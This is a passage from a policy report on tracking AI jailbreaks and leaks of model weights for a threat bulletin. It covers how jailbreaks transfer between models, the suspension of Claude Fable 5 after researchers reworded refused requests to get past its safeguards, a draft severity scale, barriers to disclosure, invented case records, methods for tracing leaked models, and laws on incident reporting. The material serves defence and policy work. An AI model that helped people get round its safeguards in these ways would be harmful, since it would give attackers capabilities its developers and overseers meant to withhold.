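|---|---|---|---|
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | 95.9% |
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | Llama 4 | 92.3% |
| *ICON* | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | 67.9% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

The two studies used different attacks and tests, so the table does not show that one model is safer than another. *JailBound* suggests several possible reasons why attacks transferred less well to closed models, including extra filters around the models, their size and differences in their safety training.

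Jailbreaks can also transfer better in one direction than in the other, as *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found among open models. A report that a jailbreak has moved from model X to model Y is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak found on Y will work on X. The attacks in *ContextualJailbreak* also transferred at high rates to closed models, unlike those in *JailBound*, which transferred weakly.

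Transfer rates show how far a jailbreak could spread, and a bulletin should list them separately from reports of actual use. If testers find that a method works on five models but people have used it on only one, its observed spread is one platform, though the test would still justify warning the other four developers.

Evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports do not indicate whether the two groups used the same methods.

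### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most consequential response to a jailbreak so far was to one that nobody is known to have used for harm. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too skilled at hacking for general release, so it gave the model only to selected partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

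| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a way around Fable 5's safeguards and tell Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and the Treasury Secretary |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
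| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the finding during a call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

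The government's directive barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The finding that led to the directive came from one company's researchers, and users in every country lost access within about a day of its reaching the White House.

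Accounts conflict about the hours before the directive. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complained that it did not explain the security concern either.

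Officials believed the bypass gave access to dangerous parts of Mythos. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the standard set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the finding as isolated. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency controls before Fable's release. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, but administration adviser David Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision, according to Tom's Hardware.

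Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing products over such findings would halt the release of all frontier models if the standard applied to everyone. Its 12 June statement described a demonstration that had identified a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

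Anthropic seems to have considered what this bypass had produced, while the government appears to have worried about what a bypass of Fable's safeguards might expose, given the underlying model. Evidence that weaker models could find the same flaws answers the concern about what this bypass produced. It would reassure someone with the wider concern only if they also believed that no similar bypass would reach the model's more dangerous abilities.

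Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, sided with Anthropic. The researchers had reworded a request that the model refused, and the model then helped them fix faulty code. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her view that defenders need this kind of help and that trying to block it would weaken the model for them. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter calling on the government to rescind the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws.

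Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. That partly supports Moussouris, although she had also said that nobody could meaningfully fix the vulnerability. Anthropic reported that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

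This jailbreak's spread would have been hard to count in a bulletin. Eight other models showed the same behaviour, but if they gave the help without a bypass, only Fable 5 had been jailbroken. Recording the behaviour separately from the bypass would avoid counting nine affected platforms when there may have been only one.

### A draft scale for severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

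Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on;
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

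If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to reach a provisional level. They cannot lower this level, but they can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored highly, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score CJS-0, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. Because the score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, a bulletin would have to date every score.

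Because this baseline moves, a jailbreak that reveals a particular kind of flaw scores lower as more companies release models that can find such flaws, even though attackers as a group have become more capable. The score measures what one jailbreak adds, so authorities would need another way to track the overall danger.

The Fable rating would probably also have depended on the baseline. If assessors accepted Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. An official concerned about the model's hidden abilities might not accept that rating, especially since Anthropic had drafted the scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises a similar concern about who owns the scale and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation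 already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

None of the four axes records persistence or observed spread. "Breadth" refers to the number of tasks, not to spread. Discoverability comes closer, since a public technique is easier to copy, but it measures access, not use. Two equally powerful jailbreaks on public websites would get identical axis scores even if nobody used the first and people in 30 countries used the second for ten months. Assessors could raise the second one's level at their discretion, but a reader who saw only "CJS-3" would not know why.

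Software security has had the same problem. Resilient Cyber notes that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of a software flaw's severity, does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Security teams therefore combine it with other evidence, such as the estimated probability that the flaw will be exploited within the next 30 days. An AI bulletin could likewise print the CJS level beside the number of countries and platforms and the date of the latest report.

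Whether someone is actually using a jailbreak affects how Anthropic plans to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Why researchers may not report jailbreaks

An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to tell, whereas Amazon could call the Treasury Secretary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks to developers, and they describe the difficulties partly from that experience.

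Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many software companies promise not to punish researchers for good-faith testing, which is known as a safe harbour. But they often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, so the promise may not apply. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may therefore be admitting to a breach of contract.

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers must be accepted onto a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements cover even jailbreaks the company has since fixed, and do not clearly allow researchers to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The people who run a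 bulletin might therefore never learn that a jailbreak had spread between platforms, even if the person who found it knew.

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and inform other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but other governments would depend on someone passing the warning on.

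Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, at the address it gives for model problems, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Google argues that vulnerability programmes do not suit jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

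Developers usually grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria. They have an incentive to grade low, because a serious jailbreak is bad publicity. Researchers have the opposite incentive if a higher grade brings them money or recognition, so an independent assessor would be useful to both. Lawyers have also warned that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could later be used to sue them.

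Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. Researchers could publish their findings after developers had a limited period to make repairs. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

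Some secrecy would still be necessary until developers had blocked a jailbreak. A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold many working jailbreaks. It could reduce the damage by deleting full prompts once the affected developers had copied them into their tests, but it would then have less evidence for reclassifying old reports.

### An invented jailbreak from first report to return

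The example below uses an invented jailbreak, J-31, to show how the record layout and the three measures proposed earlier would apply. The published record leaves out the method. Staff keep the prompts in a restricted file and give them only to developers who need to test their models.

| Date | What happens | What staff record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A researcher in Ireland shows company A that the method works on its model A1 | First detection; hazard; Ireland; platform A |
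| 2 April | Company B finds the method in its own records, a day after it began searching | Second platform |
| 11 April | Police in Portugal link a fraud to the method | First incident; second country |
| 18 May | Company A changes its filter and retries 300 saved prompts, none of which works | Ended on A1 |
| 20 May | A firm in Chile reports attempts on platform B | Third country |
| 22 June | Company B detects another use and then blocks the method, but does not publish a test | Latest detection |
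| 31 December | Six calendar months have passed without a report | Silent on platform B; case closed |
| 19 January | A tester in Ireland finds that the saved prompts work on A2, which company A released five days earlier | Re-emergence; A2 affected |
| 9 February | Company A applies the old filter to A2 and repeats the test successfully | Ended on A2 |

By the end of January, reports of jailbreak J-31 had arrived in five of the eleven months since first detection, so its persistence was about 45 per cent. Both companies had searched for it from July to December, so staff could enter those months as zeros instead of leaving them blank. J-31 had reached three countries in 77 days and a second platform in 29 days.

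Company B later searches its older records and finds that someone used the method on 15 March. Staff keep 2 April as the date of detection and add 15 March as the date of first known use. The jailbreak therefore reached the second platform within 11 days of the first report, and company B took another 18 days to detect it.

Staff treat the January case as the same threat because the old prompts worked unchanged and the old filter stopped them again.

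Assessors lower J-31's severity score from CJS-2 in March to CJS-1 in January, because by then several public models can do some, but not all, of the same tasks without a jailbreak. The problem returns in January, so a reader who saw only the scores would wrongly think it was fading.

The return was also avoidable. Company A had kept the 300 prompts since May and could have tried them on A2 before releasing it.

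## Tracking leaks of model weights

Company A stopped the invented jailbreak J-31 by changing a filter on its own servers. It could not do this for a stolen copy of its model, which would run on computers outside its control. In a letter to Meta that the US Senate (2023) published, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that companies can update centralised models in response to abuse, while a model like Meta's LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

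After reports of a leak stop, a bulletin's staff would usually have to assume that somebody still has the file, because copies can remain on private disks that no authority can inspect. With a jailbreak, testers can try it again to see whether it still works.

However, a leaked model adds less to what criminals can do once better models are freely available, and a person who has a copy may be unable to use it. After LLaMA leaked, the AI researcher Stella Biderman said most people did not own the hardware to run its largest version, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A bulletin should therefore record separately whether copies exist and how dangerous they currently are.

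Notice of a leak is most valuable before many people have copied the file, when police may still be able to seize the thief's computer and websites can prepare to block uploads. Once thousands of people have the file, notice can still help potential victims prepare, but it cannot contain the leak.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

Journalists and officials use words such as "leak" and "theft" for several kinds of events, which differ in what outsiders obtain and what the developer can do in response.

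| Event | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of weights | A copy of the model, without permission | Ask websites to remove public copies, but not recall private ones |
| Deliberate open release | A copy of the model, with permission and usually a licence | Change later versions, but not recall the published one |
| Unauthorised access to a hosted model | Use of the model on the company's servers | Close the account or cancel the stolen password |
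| Distillation | The model's answers, which they use to train a new model | Block further access, but not withdraw answers already collected |

A leak has much the same technical result as an open release, since in both cases strangers can run and alter the model. They differ in whether the developer agreed and could test the model first. If an intruder gains unauthorised access but doesn't copy the weights, the access usually ends when the company cancels the password, so a bulletin could treat it much like any other account break-in.

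Distillation causes the most confusion. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described distillation by Chinese companies as "stealing". The companies included Moonshot, which developed the model Kimi K3. Transformer notes that no outsider knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. Either way, distillation produces new weights. If a bulletin recorded it as a theft of weights, websites would search for copies of a file that had never left the American company.

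Anthropic's leaks in March 2026 were not any of these four events. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a setting that made uploaded files public by default exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about the unreleased Mythos model. Days later, the company accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that this second leak exposed the software that surrounds the model and tells it how to use other tools, but not the model's weights. Someone with only this code could not run Claude on their own computer, although a security researcher told Nolan that it might help skilled attackers get around Claude's safeguards.

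The OECD's news monitor has at least two records of the code leak. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) combines the leak with Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies had used networks of accounts to copy Claude's capabilities through distillation. OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026) combines it with the exposure of the documents. Someone searching the monitor for model thefts could find the first record and conclude that Claude's weights had leaked.

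The explanation in the second record labels the leak an incident rather than a hazard because it violated intellectual property rights, even though the record's AI-generated summary says that no direct harm has occurred. By that reasoning, a leak of proprietary weights would be an incident as soon as it happened, though reporting laws may not treat a leak without proven harm as one.

### Three confirmed leaks

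**NovelAI, 2022.** NovelAI is an online service that writes stories and generates anime-style images. Its US developer, Anlatan, suffered a breach in early October 2022. In a copyright notice that the code-sharing website GitHub published on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) confirmed that its model and development code were circulating. It asked GitHub to remove one user's repository (project folder) and 23 forks (copies made by other users). Anlatan said it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before.

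NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use. The weights were online by 11 September 2024, when a user suggested corrections to the accompanying page (TheFresh (2024), in *Update README.md*). NovelAI does not say whether this is the model that leaked. If it is, a bulletin that had listed the file as stolen would have to record that people could now lawfully download it under a licence.

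Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to download the whole package through BitTorrent, which lets users share files directly with each other. *Runaway LLaMA* says the package contained models in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. CyberScoop reported that various torrents soon offered it.

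Meta never explicitly announced that its model had leaked. Its spokesperson said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. Better evidence came from Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher who told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository for downloading LLaMA. GitHub acted against that repository and its forks, 403 in all, but the notice could not stop people from sharing the model by torrent.

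Blumenthal and Hawley put "leak" in quotation marks. In their view, Meta had distributed the model so freely that the company must have expected it to become public. They asked how many researchers had received the weights and how Meta had vetted those researchers. The answers would have mattered for detection too, because each recipient is a possible source of a leak.

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected that the model came from the French company Mistral, partly because it used Mistral's prompt format. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of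 new open source AI model*.

Mensch did not ask for the files to be removed, but commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* also found no sign that Mistral planned to have the model removed. By then the model was old, and Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2, so the company may have had little to lose.

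No developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft or leak of its weights between January 2025 and early October 2026. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none occurred. The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks all became known because somebody posted the files publicly, and a government or criminal group that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to do that.

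### Recognising a leaked model

The simplest way to recognise a leaked file is by its hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single number in a file produces a completely different hash. A developer can send the hash to every major hosting website without sending the model. The websites can then automatically block any upload that matches, and false alarms are extremely rare.

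But a hash can identify only exact copies of a file. Many people quantise a model before sharing it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a cheaper computer. A model with 70 billion numbers takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and 35 gigabytes at four bits. The smaller file behaves much like the original but has a different hash. Fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) or saving the same numbers in another format also changes the hash. The leaked Miqu files were already quantised, and another user published an unquantised version within days. A website that blocked only the hashes of the first files would have let the second version through.

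A developer can prepare for this by putting a mark in the model. One kind, a canary, is a random string that the developer makes the model memorise. If a suspect model can complete the string, it probably comes from the same source. If each customer receives a different mark, the developer may also be able to tell whose copy leaked. Mensch said that Miqu was watermarked and that a customer's employee had leaked it, but neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reports whether the watermark led Mistral to that customer.

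For models without a mark, researchers have developed statistical tests. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, from 2025, relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually makes only limited changes to a model. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) works as follows:

1. The tester sends many random, varied prompts to the suspect model and to the model it may derive from.
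2. The tester sends the same prompts to several control models that are known to be unrelated.
3. The tester measures how often the suspect's outputs match those of each of the other models.
4. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches even the closest control, the tester concludes that it derives from the parent.

Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect model's next word matches the leaked model's 620 times and the closest control's 410 times. That difference is much too large to be chance. If the figures were 430 and 410, chance could easily explain the difference, and the tester could not draw a conclusion.

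The controls should include other models built on the same base model as the leaked one. Mistral built Miqu on Llama 2, so another company's model built on Llama 2 might resemble Miqu without deriving from it. A tester who used only controls from other model families could mistake that model for a copy of Miqu.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether one model derives from another, based on the order in which the original model saw its training data. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the old text are still visible. Similarly, every training example leaves some trace in a language model, but later examples weaken the traces of earlier ones. A model derived from leaked weights should therefore tend to recognise examples from late in the original training better than those from early on. Because the developer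 shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should not show the same pattern.

This method works even if the developer did not alter the model beforehand, which a canary requires. It also does not rely on secret test questions, which could stop working if a thief trained the copy on them. It can work from text the suspect model has produced, which would help if criminals kept the model itself hidden. But the tester needs to know the original training order, so in practice the developer would have to run the test or give its training records to someone it trusted. A bulletin's staff might therefore find the result hard to check.

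A positive result on either test may not show how the suspect model came to resemble the original. A distilled model has learned from the original's answers, so it might match the original's outputs more often than an unrelated model would. The training-order test checks for any statistical dependence on the original training run, which distillation could in principle create. Before calling a model stolen, investigators would want other evidence, such as server logs of somebody copying the files.

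Few uploads derive from a leaked model, so if a website tested every upload, even a small error rate could produce mostly false alarms, as with jailbreak detectors. The tests are better suited to checking a single upload that already looks suspicious.

Arguments about a model's origin are difficult to settle without testing. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (the Japanese means "suspected copyright infringement"), a user linked an anime image model to the NovelAI leak. The user posted what appears to be a November 2022 notice from Anlatan to Google about an online notebook that distributed the leaked files. Another participant replied that Anlatan had sent no notice about this model and told readers not to trust throwaway accounts. Staff could record such a claim, but they should not count the model as a derivative unless a test or the developer confirms it.

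### Measuring spread and re-emergence

A bulletin could measure the spread of a leak with three separate counts:

- **Mirrors:** the places from which anyone can download a copy, such as a torrent or a page on a hosting website.
- **Downloads:** the number of times people have fetched the file, where the host records it.
- **Derived models:** altered versions, such as quantised or fine-tuned ones, that a test or other evidence has linked to the leaked model.

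None of these shows how many people have the model. One person may download it three times, or download it once and give it to 50 colleagues. Torrents have no central counter, so the download total may leave out the main source of copies.

Mirrors are also easy to miscount. The NovelAI repositories contained links for downloading the leaked software, so several could depend on the same file and would all stop working if its host removed it. The counts of 24 repositories in Anlatan's notice and 403 in LLaMA's case therefore measure how many accounts helped spread a leak, not how many separate copies of the weights existed. Staff should check where each link leads and count each destination once.

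Searching by name is also unreliable. The repository that Anlatan wanted removed and seven of its forks had "ImageAI" in their names, while the other 16 forks had "NovelAI". A GitHub search for only the product's name would have missed eight of the 24 repositories.

Counting countries works for drugs but is less useful for leaked weights, because a server's location is a poor guide to who downloads from it, and a torrent may have users in dozens of countries within a day. Counting the countries that have reported harm from the leaked model would be more informative, though the count would usually lag far behind the copying.

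A leak re-emerges when a public copy or derivative appears after a set period in which staff looked for public copies and found none. A new mirror that appears while others are still online counts as further spread. Anlatan's complaint about a repeat offender therefore does not prove that the leak had re-emerged, because other copies may have been online throughout. Re-emergence refers only to public availability, since the private copy used for the new upload had existed all along.

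### An invented leak from suspicion to return

The invented record below, L-4, tracks the theft of a model called D2 from company D. For each date, the third column lists what staff could reasonably know, and the fourth lists what they could not.

| Date | What happens | What is known | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Company D notices that one of its servers sent 400 gigabytes to an outside address overnight | The transfer was large enough to contain D2, which takes up 380 gigabytes | Whether it did contain D2 |
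| 6 February | Logs show that a contractor's account opened the weight files just before the transfer | Theft is probable | Who has the files, and whether the contractor or an intruder used the account |
| 20 February | A seller on a closed forum offers D2 and posts part of a file as proof; its numbers match the company's | Theft is confirmed | Whether anyone has bought a copy |
| 9 March | A torrent and pages on two hosting websites offer the full model; the hashes match | The leak is public, with three mirrors | How many people have downloaded it |
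| 11 March | Both websites remove their copies | One mirror remains | How many private copies exist |
| 2 April | A quantised version appears on a third website; its hash does not match, but an origin test links it to D2 | There are two mirrors and one derived model | Whether other altered versions are online under different names |
| 15 May | The third website has removed its copy, and nobody is sharing the torrent any more | Staff can find no public copy | Whether private copies are in use |
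| 9 December | A version of D2 without its safety training appears on a fourth website | The leak has re-emerged, with a second derived model | Who kept the model, and whether they had already used it to cause harm |

Staff had 34 days from the suspicious transfer, and 17 days from confirmation, before the first public copy appeared. During that time company D could have sent D2's hash to hosting websites, which might then have blocked the two uploads of 9 March, but this could not have stopped the torrent. If the company had waited for proof that someone had been harmed, it would have missed the whole period.

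Public copies were available in four of the ten months since the first one appeared (March, April, May and December), so the persistence of public availability is 40 per cent, provided that staff searched every month. A reader could mistake this figure for a sign that the threat was absent for most of the year, so the record should state next to it that staff assume private copies have existed continuously since 3 February. The quiet period from June to November would justify the status "silent" but not "ended".

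Staff would also need to correct the record if the early evidence turned out to be wrong. Suppose company D had found on 8 February that the transfer was a routine backup to a new supplier. Staff would then mark the case as a false alarm and tell everyone who had received the notice. This is one reason to state in each notice whether a theft is suspected, probable or confirmed.

### Whether to alert the public

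A public alert about a leak can reach people who are not on any official list. Small hosting websites learn what to look for, other developers can check whether the same intruder has entered their systems, and banks can prepare if the model is good at fraud. The alert can also discourage people from spreading the files. After LLaMA leaked, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

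Everyone else who sees the same alert learns that there are leaked weights to find. If the model is still for sale on a closed forum, the developer's confirmation assures buyers that it is genuine, which may raise the price. The thief also learns that investigators have noticed. Miqu was already attracting attention before Mensch commented, but its users were only guessing at its origin until he confirmed it.

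Requests for removal can provoke more copying. In a Hugging Face discussion called *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked for Miqu to be taken down out of respect for Mistral, and others replied that they would share it by torrent or upload it again. These replies came from a few people, some of them plainly joking, and don't show that anyone followed through. But one determined user could put a removed model back online.

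An alert does less harm when a leak is already widely known. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that people had copied the Claude Code source across GitHub within hours of the leak. The opening post of *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, assumed that talking about the leak would do no further damage because there were already a thousand forks, and invited the moderators to delete the post if that was wrong. A bulletin's staff could similarly consider who would learn about a leak only from the alert, and whether those people were more likely to defend against the model or to download it.

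For L-4, that would favour a confidential notice in February to hosting websites, other developers and the authorities investigating the theft. A public alert makes more sense on 9 March, when anyone can download D2 and secrecy mainly keeps potential victims uninformed. The alert could describe what the model can do, which kinds of fraud or attack to expect and how to report a copy. It would not need to include the torrent's name or a link. The hashes could go to websites privately, because someone with a file's hash can sometimes use it to search for a copy.

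Some leaks would justify an earlier public alert, even if it helped the seller. If D2 could find serious flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals might need the 17 days between confirmation and publication to install fixes. Staff could first try to warn the hospitals privately, but a warning sent to thousands of organisations is unlikely to stay secret for long.

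## Reporting duties in different jurisdictions

In the invented leak L-4, company D could choose when to warn hosting websites and the public, but it might have less choice about telling the authorities. Several jurisdictions require AI developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time, and others have general cybersecurity rules that cover some of the same events. The laws differ most in their triggers, the facts that oblige a company to report. Most of the AI laws require a report only after somebody has come to harm.

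The table shows reporting duties as of December 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from The Paypers' summary of the Illinois law or Transformer's summary of the Frontier Act.

| Regime and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73; the high-risk rules it depends on start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country of the incident | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Member states decide |
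| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the voluntary Code of Practice; in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | As above | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
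| California, SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, police or another suitable authority | Exempt from the public records law | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Closely follows California | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Office within the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour rule, as in California | Exempt from the public records law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
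| Illinois, SB 315; in force from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Similar to California | — | — | — | — |
| US Frontier Act; a bill | Frontier developers | Four kinds of incident, three of which require no harm | — | — | — | — |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules; in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks in China | Incidents above a set grade of seriousness | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and police | Officials must protect personal data and business secrets | Under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws |
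| South Korea, AI Basic Act; in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | No trigger for individual incidents; they report on their risk management | None for individual incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | No separate rule for incident reports | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
| India, cybersecurity directions of 2022; in force | Companies, service providers and government bodies | Listed cyber incidents, including data theft and attacks on AI systems | 6 hours | CERT-In, the national cyber response team | Limits on identifying those affected | Prison for up to a year, a fine or both |

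### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, and which one applies depends on the product. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". A chatbot that criminals misuse would normally come under Article 55, if it came under either article.

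Both duties depend on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the four harms in the table. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably contributed, and no later than the deadline. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The national authority must then notify the European Commission immediately, so the Commission should learn of a serious incident in Portugal even if the Portuguese authorities take no other action.

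Article 55 doesn't give a reporting deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, does. A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

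The Code counts the exfiltration of model weights (copying them out of the company's systems) as a serious cybersecurity breach, but Article 3(49) does not mention it. A developer that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that a theft that caused no further harm is not a serious incident. The AI Office might reply that losing a valuable model is itself serious harm to property. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so this disagreement could involve a large developer.

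In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until those duties apply. The postponement does not cover the duties for general-purpose AI models in Article 55.

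The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 73. It published a draft in September 2025, nearly two months after the Act's deadline. Such guidelines show companies how the Commission interprets the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

### California and New York

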